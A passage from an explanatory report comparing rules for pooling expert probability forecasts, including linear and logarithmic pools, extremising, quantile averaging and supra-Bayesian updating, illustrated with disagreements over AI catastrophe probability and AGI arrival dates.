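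For moderate probabilities, the choice between linear and logarithmic pooling makes little difference. Neyman gives the example of three equally trusted weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool 31%. The gap is much larger when one forecast is close to zero. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives the example of one expert at 0.1% and another at 50%, for which the linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%.

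In the catastrophe case, the linear pool of 0.12% and 20% with equal weights is 10.06%. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The geometric mean of 1 to 832 and 1 to 4 is about 1 to 58, a probability of 1.7%.

The sixfold gap arises because 0.12% is nearly zero on the percentage scale but far from 20% in log-odds. The linear pool is therefore roughly half the concerned group's figure, however low the sceptics' estimate is. If the sceptics had said 0.012%, the linear pool would still be 10.0%, while the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.54%.

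### Two interpretations of the gap

The linear pool suits a reader who thinks one of the groups is right but doesn't know which. Each group's weight is the probability the reader assigns to that group being right. If the concerned group and the sceptics each have a 50% chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%.

The logarithmic pool averages the strength of the experts' evidence. Neyman explains this by supposing that the experts start from the same prior and then each see different evidence. Evidence adds to log-odds, so averaging their log-odds gives the belief of someone who started from that prior and saw evidence of average strength. In *Support for geometric pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart derive conditions under which this kind of pooling gives the answer an ideal reader would reach by treating the experts' opinions as data, but they describe the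 conditions as restrictive.

The catastrophe case doesn't fit this account well. By the end of an eight-week debate, the two groups had heard much of the same evidence and many of the same arguments. They probably still disagreed because they interpreted the evidence differently or had started from different views, so the assumption of a common prior is doubtful. This favours the linear pool. But a linear pool with equal weights can't go below 10% here, however good the sceptics' argument is. If they had proved that some necessary step towards catastrophe was impossible, a reader's estimate should be lower than that.

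Neyman and Roughgarden defend the logarithmic pool on the assumption that the experts are calibrated. A calibrated expert who says 0.1% must have strong evidence against the event, while an expert who says 50% may have no evidence at all, so the pool should be much closer to 0.1%. Their results on learning the best weights over a long series of forecasts depend on this assumption, because without it one tiny probability for an event that then happens can cause a loss too large to recover from. Nobody has been able to check whether the sceptics are calibrated at 0.12% for events like this one.

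Another way to choose a pool is by scoring rule. Neyman and Roughgarden describe their earlier result, which matches each proper scoring rule to the pool with the largest guaranteed improvement over trusting a random expert. This is the linear pool for the Brier score and the logarithmic pool for the logarithmic score. In the catastrophe case, the linear pool's Brier penalty is 0.0099 below the two groups' average penalty, whether or not catastrophe happens. The logarithmic pool improves on the groups' average logarithmic score by 0.095, also in both outcomes.

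The logarithmic score punishes tiny probabilities most harshly, but it leads to the lower estimate because the guarantee concerns the outcome in which the pool improves least. On this score, the linear pool improves on a random expert by 1.87 if there is a catastrophe but only by 0.006 if there isn't. Lowering the estimate to 1.7% makes the two improvements equal. A reader who cares much more about being prepared for a catastrophe than about a slightly better score if there isn't one has little reason to want them equal.

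### Properties that the pools keep or lose

A pooling method satisfies marginalisation if merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. In Neyman's example, one forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The logarithmic pool of these forecasts gives sun 75%. But if each forecaster first merges cloud and rain into "no sun", the logarithmic pool gives sun 68%. The linear pool gives sun 67.5% in both cases.

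This failure can greatly change estimates of AI risk. Suppose two experts both put AI catastrophe at 10%. One attributes 9.9 percentage points of this to AI systems escaping control and 0.1 to human misuse, and the other does the reverse. If we pool their totals, the linear and logarithmic pools both give 10%. If we instead pool escape, misuse and no catastrophe as three separate outcomes and then add the first two, the linear pool still gives 10%, but the logarithmic pool gives 2.2%, less than a quarter of the total both experts gave.

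The lower figure is sometimes right. In another of Neyman's examples, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each divides almost all their probability equally between the two beds they didn't check. The linear pool gives the third bed just under 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%, which is much more sensible. So the 2.2% is reasonable if each AI expert has good evidence against the other's kind of catastrophe. It is a serious mistake if each just hasn't thought much about the other's kind.

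A pooling method is externally Bayesian if it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before pooling or the reader updates the pool afterwards. The logarithmic pool has this property because evidence that adds the same amount to every expert's log-odds adds that amount to their mean. Suppose both groups in the catastrophe case see a warning sign that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming. The sceptics' 0.12% rises to 1.2% and the concerned group's 20% rises to 71%. The logarithmic pool of these new figures is 14.8%, the same as updating the original pool of 1.7% directly. The linear pool lacks the property, since pooling the new figures gives 36% but updating the original pool of 10.06% gives 53%.

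The linear pool's inconsistency disappears if the weights change too. The concerned group considered the warning sign about 2.8 times as likely as the sceptics did, so a reader who started out undecided between them should now give the concerned group a weight of 73%. With these weights, the linear pool of the new figures is also 53%. Someone who uses the linear pool because one of the groups may be right should therefore revise the weights as evidence comes in.

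The logarithmic pool also lets any expert veto an outcome, because if one expert gives it a probability of zero, the pool does too, however confident everyone else is. Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered zero for extinction from AI. The answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers cannot be pooled logarithmically, because they include both 0% and 100%. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022), a study that interviewed eight experts about steel flows in the United States, calls the linear pool more conservative because it includes every value that any expert finds plausible.

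No pool has every property one might want. Another such property is event-wise independence, which *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) defines as the requirement that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List show in related work that, with at least three possible outcomes, only linear pools meet this requirement and also keep certain whatever every expert considers certain. But a linear pool with fixed weights isn't externally Bayesian unless one expert has all the weight. For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool meets all three requirements, so the conflict arises only when we divide catastrophe into types or dates.

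Event-wise independence isn't obviously desirable. Dietrich and List point out that some events are more basic than others, so it may make sense to pool the basic ones first. Estimates of AI risk often multiply the probabilities of several steps, and then even simple averaging gives different results depending on whether we average before or after multiplying. Suppose one expert gives AGI an 80% chance and catastrophe a 1% chance if AGI arrives, for an overall risk of 0.8%. Another gives 20% and 40%, for an overall risk of 8%. The average of the overall risks is 4.4%. Averaging each step first gives 50% × 20.5%, or about 10%, which is higher than either expert's estimate.

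The statistician Dennis Lindley replied to such results that a pool need not behave like one person's belief. On this view, only the credence of the reader who uses the experts' figures has to be consistent. That reader may know that two of the experts rely on the same source, which a formula that uses only their figures cannot take into account. Lindley's reply weakens the case against any particular pool, but it also gives readers less reason to use a fixed formula at all.

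Dietrich and List conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling may be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones, while geometric pooling may be justified on epistemic grounds. A procedural ground might be that each committee member deserves an equal say. Their verdict on linear pooling seems too harsh for a reader who thinks that one of two experts is right, because the linear pool then follows from the rules of probability. But that is a strong assumption, and few surveys give any reason to make it.

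### The date case

The linear pool of the two experts' distributions has one peak at 2032 and another at 2052. Its 90% range runs from about 2028 to 2056. This range is a misleading summary because the pool has about 45% of its probability in each expert's 90% range and under 5% in the decade between those ranges.

The logarithmic pool has a single peak exactly where the linear pool dips. When both experts have normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the pool is also normal, with that standard deviation and a mean halfway between theirs. Here it is centred on 2042 with a 90% range of about 2037–2047, a period to which each expert gave less than 5%.

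In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) combined experts' opinions for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. They chose linear pooling partly because the logarithmic pool of distributions that barely overlap can put most of its probability on values that no expert considers likely. They also point out that if experts give absolute limits, the logarithmic pool runs only from the highest minimum to the lowest maximum, and doesn't exist if the ranges are disjoint.

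A large rescaling constant is a sign of this problem. With two experts and equal weights, the constant is 1 divided by the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures overlap. In the catastrophe case the coefficient is 0.91, so rescaling hardly changes anything. In the date case it is about 0.004, so the logarithmic pool is a tiny overlap between two tails, multiplied by about 260.

The shape of those tails is also what people know least about. In a normal distribution, probability falls by a larger factor with each step away from the centre, so the logarithmic pool peaks at the midpoint. If each expert's probability instead falls off exponentially on both sides of the central date, with the same 90% range as before, the logarithmic pool is flat from 2032 to 2052 and has a 90% range of about 2031–2053. If the tails are much fatter still, the logarithmic pool has two peaks, like the linear one.

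Another objection is that, for normal distributions, the width of the logarithmic pool doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If B's central date were 2152, the pool would be centred on 2092 and its 90% range would still span only ten years, even though such a large disagreement between two confident experts ought to make a reader less sure of the date.

Another method is to average the quantiles. A and B's 5th percentiles, 2027 and 2047, average to 2037, and their 95th percentiles, 2037 and 2057, average to 2047. The logarithmic pool gives the same range, but only because the standard deviations are equal. If two experts both centre on 2032 but have standard deviations of 1 and 10 years, averaging their quantiles gives a standard deviation of 5.5 years. The linear pool gives 7.1, and the logarithmic pool gives 1.4 because the more confident expert has far more influence on it.

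The linear pool seems better for the date case. If A and B have different theories of what drives AI progress, a reader should prepare for both an early date and a late one, and 2042 may be the worst single date to plan for. An average would make more sense if the experts were like two noisy instruments measuring the same thing. But two instruments with standard errors of 3 years should almost never give readings 20 years apart, so the reader would have to conclude that the stated errors were too small.

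### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

The variance of a linear pool has two parts. Suppose expert i has weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the pool's mean is μ. The average of the squared date under expert i's distribution is σᵢ² + μᵢ². Taking the weighted average over the experts and subtracting μ² gives

variance of the pool = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The first term is the experts' average uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between them. In the date case they are 9 and 100, so the pool's standard deviation is √109, or about 10.4 years, and disagreement accounts for 92% of the variance.

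*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* applies this decomposition to real forecasts. Panellists gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for each quantity. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves into a linear pool. Across all such questions, forecasters' own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement between them 51%. For the proportion of US work hours that generative AI will assist, the share from forecasters' own uncertainty fell from 65% in forecasts for 2025 to 53% in forecasts for 2030.

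The date case is therefore much more extreme than a typical question on the panel. For two experts with standard deviations of 3 years, the two parts of the variance are equal when their central dates are 6 years apart, though their 90% ranges still overlap. The panel's shares are approximate, because the variance depends heavily on the tails and the researchers had to extrapolate everything outside the middle half of each forecast.

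A linear pool also tends to be wider than one expert's range. For work hours in 2030, the pool's 25th and 75th percentiles were 7.3% and 34.6%, while the median expert's were 9% and 28%. The pool can be too wide. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites work showing that the linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated.

### Weights, medians and trimming

Both pools need weights. The default is equal weights, but some analysts base them on past performance. Others use citations or the experts' opinions of one another, but Dong and colleagues note criticism that these methods often exclude people who work mainly in industry and have produced inaccurate results. Weights can also correct for who chose to answer. In the panel's first wave, 28% of the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Reducing that group's weight to match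 its share of the invitations made no meaningful difference to the results.

Sometimes the choice of weights hardly matters. de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2018), in *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions*, combined four experts' opinions about how likely a piece of equipment was to survive, with average estimates from 70% to 95%. One method gave all the weight to a single expert and another gave nearly equal weights to all four, but the pooled distributions were similar. They expect this only when opinions are not radically different. In the catastrophe case, the weights matter a great deal, especially for the logarithmic pool:

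| Weight on the sceptical group | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

Most surveys of AI experts report a median, which avoids some of these problems. One absurd answer can't move it far, and with an odd number of experts it is the same whether we calculate it from probabilities or log-odds. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a minority with high estimates raised the mean (a linear pool with equal weights) to more than three times the median. The median doesn't depend on how high those estimates are, which is a disadvantage if the minority knows something the others don't.

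Medians may also fail to sum to 100%. If three experts each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%, for a total of 30%. For this reason, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports means for its questions about scenarios. With only two estimates, as in the catastrophe case, the median doesn't help because it is the average of the two, so we still have to choose a scale for averaging them.

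Trimming removes the most extreme answers before pooling. It is especially useful for the logarithmic pool, because one tiny probability can lower the result a lot. If nine experts say 10% and a tenth says one in a billion, the linear pool is 9% but the logarithmic pool is 1.7%. Removing the highest and lowest answers raises the logarithmic pool to 10%.

In 2022, eleven Samotsvety forecasters estimated the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe prevents sufficiently advanced AI first. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine, which gave 25%. Trimming had little effect because the two extremes roughly balanced. Using all eleven answers would have given about 27%.

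The choice of forecasters mattered more. Five of the eleven had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined, and their aggregate was 14%. The highest and lowest answers also differed by a factor of about 350 in odds, compared with 208 between the medians in the catastrophe case. Samotsvety's 25% is a reasonable summary of its forecasters' views, but it doesn't show how much they disagreed, even though they belonged to one small group and had discussed the same long report on AI risk together.

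### Extremising

A pool can be too cautious when experts have different evidence. Neyman illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, which raises their probability of heads on the next flip from one-half to two-thirds. Linear and logarithmic pooling both then give two-thirds. This is correct if the experts saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the answer should be three-quarters.

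Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled probability further out. People often do it by multiplying the pooled log-odds by some factor greater than 1, which moves the estimate away from 50%. Neyman's version moves it away from the experts' shared prior instead. If the prior has log-odds L₀ and the experts' log-odds are L₁ to Lₙ, the result is

L = L₀ + w₁(L₁ − L₀) + … + wₙ(Lₙ − L₀),

where the weights can now add up to more than 1. If the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, every weight should be 1, so that the formula adds up all the evidence. Most experts share much of their evidence, and Neyman cites work in which weights that added up to 2 did well on real questions.

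The two versions agree for a coin flip, where the prior is 50%, but for AI catastrophe they can move the pool in opposite directions. Extremising the logarithmic pool by a factor of 2 away from 50% lowers it from 1.7% to 0.03%, a quarter of the sceptics' own estimate. Extremising it away from a prior of 10% lowers it to 0.27%, but extremising it away from a prior of 1% raises it to 2.9%, because 1.7% is then evidence of more danger than the prior implied. Nobody knows whether the two groups shared a prior, or what it was.

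The usual argument for extremising is also weak here. It assumes that the experts have different evidence pointing the same way, but these two groups spent eight weeks exchanging evidence and still disagreed. If either group has made a mistake in reasoning, multiplying the log-odds will amplify it.

Pushing a small probability towards zero is dangerous because it risks a large loss for a tiny gain. On the logarithmic score, going from 1.7% to 0.03% improves the penalty by 0.017 if there is no catastrophe and worsens it by 4.0 if there is one. The score may understate the practical harm. A government that takes 1.7% seriously might pay for precautions that it would reject at 0.03%, and the whole difference would come from a correction factor developed on questions with much less extreme probabilities.

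## How pooling rules have done on questions with known answers

For yes-or-no events with known outcomes, the logarithmic pool has scored slightly better than the linear pool. For quantities, the linear pool has been better at avoiding overconfidence. But no tests seem to have used probabilities as small as 0.12% or forecasts that look decades ahead, so the results are weak evidence about which pool to use in the catastrophe case.

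### Yes-or-no events

Much of the data comes from a tournament on world politics that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts by over 1,300 people on 69 events. Its extremised logarithmic pool beat several common methods, including the linear pool and the median. The logarithmic pool without extremising also beat those two.

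A larger comparison covers 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Lower scores are better:

| Pool | Brier, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Logarithmic, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Logarithmic | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
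| Linear, extremised | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Logarithmic, extremised | 0.126 | 0.391 | 0.111 | 0.350 |

All of these scores are far better than the Brier score of 0.230 from always answering 36%, the share of questions that resolved yes. With equal weights, switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool improves the Brier score by 0.008. Giving recent forecasts more weight improves the linear pool's score by 0.016, so favoring recent forecasts mattered more than the choice of formula.

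The logarithmic pool seems to lead mostly because it gives more extreme probabilities. With equal weights, its lead on the logarithmic score is 0.029, but extremising both pools cuts that to 0.008. A reader who knew only that these forecasters were too cautious could have got most of the benefit by extremising the linear pool.

The extremised scores also make extremising look too good, because they use factors of 1.5 to 1.6 that did well in hindsight. On much the same questions, a factor of 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse than not extremising. The best factor also changes over time. Metaculus forecasters were considerably underconfident before 2020 but only slightly so afterwards, and over about 200 later questions extremising made no clear difference.

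Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, studied why pooling helps by splitting forecasters' errors into random noise, systematic bias and missing information. They used four years of IARPA tournament questions that were open for up to 180 days. For untrained forecasters, the linear pool improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but lost about 0.02 of that by pulling probabilities towards 50% and discarding some information. Averaging on a scale similar to log-odds almost eliminated the pull towards 50%.

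A more elaborate method, which in effect extremises, did best overall, but it did worse than plain averaging on the log-odds-like scale when nearly all the forecasters were on the same team. Teammates had already shared what they knew, so their remaining disagreement was mostly noise, and the method partly treated that noise as separate evidence. The two groups in the catastrophe case debated for a long time, so they resemble teammates more than strangers, but a gap as large as theirs is unlikely to be just noise.

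### Why a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

The linear pool tends to be underconfident because, mathematically, any weighted average of probabilities has this flaw when the forecasters are calibrated but sometimes disagree. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) cites a theorem to this effect by the statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting.

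Suppose half of all events of some kind happen. Two calibrated forecasters, using separate evidence, each say either 20% or 80%. When both say 80%, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, so the event happens 94% of the time, but the linear pool is only 80%. When one says 20% and the other 80%, the pool is 50%, which is correct.

The general argument uses variances. Count an outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance. For two forecasters with equal weights, the pool's covariance with the outcome is therefore the average of their variances. The variance of the pool itself is

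Var(pool) = (Var(p₁) + Var(p₂))/2 − Var(p₁ − p₂)/4,

which is smaller than that average if the forecasters ever disagree. A calibrated pool would need the covariance and the variance to be equal. In the example they are 0.09 and 0.0612, a ratio of 1.47. Multiplying the pool's distance from 50% by 1.47 turns 80% into 94%, the correct answer.

The correction moves the pool away from the average rate at which such events happen, which is 50% only in examples like this one. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, recommend the same correction for forecasts of quantities, where weighted averages have the same flaw. Nobody knows the rate for existential catastrophe, so the correction could raise or lower the pool, as with extremising away from an unknown prior. The theorem also describes an average over many questions, so it doesn't show that the pool is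 wrong in any particular disagreement. In the example, the pool was wrong only when the forecasters agreed.

The linear pool's underconfidence is a fault when the forecasters are calibrated and know different things, but it offsets some of their error when each of them is overconfident. This is an advantage when pooling ranges, because experts often make them too narrow.

### Ranges for dates and quantities

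Studies of ranges often compare the linear pool with the quantile average. The two have the same mean, but the quantile average has a lower variance. In the date case, the 90% range is about 2028–2056 for the linear pool and about 2037–2047 for the quantile average.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared the two methods on economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles did better than averaging probabilities (the linear pool), whether the linear pool was underconfident or overconfident.

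Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 49 panels with 530 experts in fields from volcanology to oil prices. The experts gave ranges for 580 quantities whose true values were known. Cooke tested whether the true values fell below, between and above the percentiles of each pooled distribution about as often as they should. At the 5% significance level, the quantile average failed in 28 panels and the equal-weight linear pool failed in 2. The quantile average failed in 15 panels even at the 0.1% level. Its central estimates were also worse, with a typical relative error of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for the linear pool.

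The linear pool was reliable even though only 26% of the individual experts passed the same test. But its distributions were wider than the quantile average's and, on Cooke's measure, only about half as informative on average.

The two results may differ because economists who forecast next year's inflation probably disagree less than Cooke's experts did, since they follow the same published data. When experts nearly agree, the two methods give similar ranges, and the linear pool's extra width may do more harm than good. But the quantile average gets no wider when the experts conflict.

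Two of Cooke's panels are the closest tests of the date case, because some of their experts gave ranges that didn't overlap. The linear pool passed easily in both. The quantile average passed in the panel of eight experts but failed in the panel of six, which was on oil, with a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion, one of its worst results. Cooke found nothing in the experts' answers that would have predicted the different results, because the difference lay in where the true values fell. Averaging quantiles in the date case therefore relies on the truth lying between A and B.

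Some simpler methods use only the ends of each range. Averaging the ends in the date case gives 2037–2047 again, while taking the earliest start and the latest end gives 2027–2057. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, tested several such methods on data from two earlier studies, measuring how often the combined ranges contained the truth and how large their errors were. All the methods reduced miscalibration to some degree, and one based on quartiles of the stated limits did best. That method doesn't help much with only two experts, because the quartiles of two numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of definition.

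*Combining Interval Forecasts* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2017) compared pooling methods using simulations and real forecasts by professionals in their own fields. No method was best in every case. The ranking depended on how overconfident the experts were and how closely their forecasts were related, and a reader of AI forecasts has no good way to measure either.

*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows theoretically that, if the experts are independent and well calibrated, taking the median of their cumulative probabilities at each value gives better calibration than averaging them (the linear pool). With only two experts, the two methods are identical.

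### How much carries over to AI risk

The choice of pool matters more in the catastrophe case than for the yes-or-no questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers of the IARPA tournament chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. When individual forecasts stay in that range, the linear and logarithmic pools usually differ by no more than about 3 percentage points, compared with 8 in the catastrophe case. Separate scores for the questions on which forecasters disagreed most would be the most useful evidence, but none seem to exist.

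These tests include almost no probabilities under 1%. The Metaculus comparison used a scale from 1% to 99%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues replaced every forecast of exactly 0% with 1%, which is more than eight times the sceptics' figure in the catastrophe case.

There are no results for horizons of decades either. Most questions in the IARPA tournament were about events less than a year away. Some of Cooke's panels studied slow processes, such as changes in ice sheets, but Cooke could score the experts only on quantities from their field that were already known. Even within two months, the elaborate method gained less from merging separate evidence in the tournament data when the outcome was further off, probably because the news that gives forecasters different information tends to arrive shortly before the outcome. The usual reason for extremising may therefore hardly apply over 75 years.

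Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, but they can't yet show which pooling rule works best for AI risk, because the AIRO dashboard's earliest published deadline for catastrophe is 2030 and models trained on similar data may share many of their errors.

A test on rare events would need a very large number of questions. Suppose that each event in a long series really has a 2% chance of happening, and that the events are independent. One forecaster always says 2% and another always says 0.1%. When an event doesn't happen, their Brier penalties are 0.0004 and 0.000001, so the wrong forecaster wins by 0.0004. When an event does happen, the penalties are 0.960 and 0.998, and the right forecaster wins by 0.038. One event therefore makes up for about 94 non-events. The chance that the wrong forecaster has the better total score is:

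| Number of questions | On the Brier score | On the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 40% | 13% |
| 500 | 7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.02% |

If the true probability of each event is 2%, a forecaster who says 0.1% has a 40% chance of getting a better Brier score over 100 questions than one who says 2%. The logarithmic score penalizes the 0.1% forecaster more heavily, so it needs fewer questions to tell them apart, but 100 is still too few. Real questions about AI disasters would require more because the same safety failures might cause several of the disasters, so the outcomes would be related.

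The two pooled estimates in the catastrophe case, 10.06% and 1.7%, are easier to tell apart. Even so, doing that from outcomes would take many independent cases, and there is only one to observe. If 10.06% were right, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 28 such cases in a row without a catastrophe.

A rule with an excellent average score can still be a bad choice for a single event. Multiplying log-odds by 1.55, the factor in the table for the Metaculus pool that gives more weight to recent forecasts, would lower the logarithmic pool in the catastrophe case from 1.7% to 0.19%. If the event then happened, the logarithmic penalty would be 2.2 higher than without extremising. Spread over 899 questions, that is about 0.0025 per question, an eighth of the average gain of 0.020 from extremising, so the rule would still look like an improvement. But a government deciding how much to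 spend on preventing an AI catastrophe faces a single event and can't spread the loss over other questions.

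## Treating the experts' numbers as data: the supra-Bayesian approach

Readers often know things that a pooling formula ignores, for example that one expert usually gives dates that are too early. In the supra-Bayesian approach, the reader starts with their own credence and treats each expert's figure like a reading from an instrument that may be biased, imprecise or share faults with the others.

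### Origins

Robert Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) considered how a decision-maker who knows little about a quantity might combine several experts' distributions for it within a Bayesian framework. In *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974), Morris presented what he called the first theory of using experts that is fully consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. It covers disagreement among experts and how much it is worth paying to consult them. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) traces the name "supra-Bayesian" to a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

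Dennis Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) developed the idea in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*. They imagine two different estimates of the chance of a major US energy crisis in the next decade. The estimates could come from two experts, or from one person who first thinks through scenarios and then uses an economic model. The two cases are formally the same, because in both an outside observer needs the probability of a crisis given the two estimates. Lindley, Tversky and Brown compare the observer to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit together. The surveyor's job is easier, however, because a surveyor can repeat a measurement, while an expert who answers the same question twice will probably remember the first answer.

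### The update step by step

Suppose the reader's prior for an AI catastrophe, before seeing the experts' figures, is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

The reader then needs a likelihood, a model of how probable each expert's answer is if the event will happen and if it won't. Suppose the reader starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks an expert is three times as likely to say 20% if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Hearing 20% raises the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%. The reader does not adopt the expert's 20%, because the update depends on how much more likely the expert is to give that answer if a catastrophe is coming.

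A second expert then says 0.12%, which the reader considers half as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The odds fall to 1.5 to 19, or about 7%. In symbols, if C is the catastrophe and q₁ and q₂ are the experts' answers,

odds(C given q₁, q₂) = odds(C) × P(q₁ | C)/P(q₁ | not C) × P(q₂ | C, q₁)/P(q₂ | not C, q₁).

The last ratio depends on q₁ because the first answer may have influenced the second expert, or both may have used the same source.

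The likelihood has to account for the experts' bias, their precision and their dependence on one another. A reader who knows about a bias can correct for it. Lindley and colleagues give the example of a meteorologist whose forecasts of a 2/3 chance of rain are followed by rain only half the time. The forecasts are still useful to someone who knows to read 2/3 as 1/2.

The more precise the reader thinks an expert's answer is, the more weight the reader gives it. In the date case, if the reader starts with no preference among years and thinks the experts' errors are independent and normal, each expert's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the variance. If the reader accepts A's standard deviation of 3 years but thinks B's is really 6, A gets four times B's weight, and the reader's central date is 2036 instead of 2042.

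### Upco, a rule with a ready-made likelihood

Easwaran and colleagues propose a shortcut called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". For a yes-or-no question, a person with credence p who meets someone with credence q moves to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)),

which is the same as multiplying the two people's odds. This is what Bayes' theorem gives if the chance that the other person reports q is proportional to q when the statement is true and to 1 − q when it is false. For example, if people report their credences in tenths, someone might say 80% with probability 8/55 if the statement is true and 2/55 if it is false. The ratio is 4, which is also the odds corresponding to 80%.

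Under Upco, agreement between experts can be evidence that raises confidence. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident in a dosage and an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident. Averaging would slightly lower the first doctor's confidence. Upco raises it to about 99.9%, which is more sensible because the two doctors are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy.

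In its basic form, Upco treats a probability of 50% on a yes-or-no question as no evidence, which can give wrong answers for unlikely events. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you that it is either 8 or 9 April, with a 50% chance of each. If you apply Upco only to the question of whether it is 8 April, her 50% has no effect and you stay at 1 in 365. If you apply it to all 365 days at once, you correctly arrive at 50% for 8 April.

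The coin example that Neyman used to explain extremising shows the same weakness. If each expert has seen a different flip land heads, the right answer is three-quarters, but applying Upco to their individual estimates of two-thirds gives four-fifths. If they instead report their whole distributions over the coin's chance of heads, multiplying those distributions gives the right answer. Richard Pettigrew and Jonathan Weisberg explain in *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) that this works because, for opinions about an objective chance, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. They argue that laypeople can therefore sometimes use it to resolve disagreements between experts.

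In the catastrophe case, basic Upco multiplies the two groups' odds and gives 0.03%, the same as extremising the logarithmic pool by a factor of 2 away from 50%. It treats the concerned group's 20% as evidence against catastrophe because 20% is below 50%. This is clearly wrong if the group started at 1% and raised its estimate to 20% because of what it learned.

Easwaran and colleagues fix this by moving the neutral point. In their example, friends planning a beach day in Southern California all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time, so a friend who says 80% tells the others nothing new. The same adjustment works for known bias. If a basketball fan tends to be too optimistic about her team, we can treat her 60% as neutral.

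### The catastrophe case

Suppose the reader and both groups began with the same probability of catastrophe, p₀, and each group then gathered independent evidence. If O₀ is the odds corresponding to p₀, and O₁ and O₂ are the groups' present odds, the reader's new odds are

O₁ × O₂ / O₀.

Each group's odds contain the starting odds once, so their product contains them twice, and dividing by O₀ removes the extra copy. With odds of 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, the answer depends heavily on p₀:

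| Shared starting probability | Strength of sceptics' evidence | Strength of concerned group's evidence | Result if independent | Result if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 250 | 23% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 0.12 | 25 | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 0.011 | 2.25 | 0.27% | 0.92% |

The strength of a group's evidence is its present odds of catastrophe divided by the starting odds. A ratio above 1 means the evidence makes catastrophe more likely, and a ratio below 1 means less likely.

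A higher starting probability leads to a lower result because the groups' present estimates are fixed. If everyone started at 0.1%, even the sceptics have become slightly more worried, and the concerned group must have found very strong evidence of danger, so the result is higher than either group's estimate. If everyone started at 10%, the sceptics must have found strong evidence of safety to reach 0.12%, while the concerned group has only about doubled its odds. Raising the starting odds tenfold multiplies the reader's own prior odds by ten but makes the evidence from each of the two groups ten times weaker as support for catastrophe, so the final odds fall tenfold.

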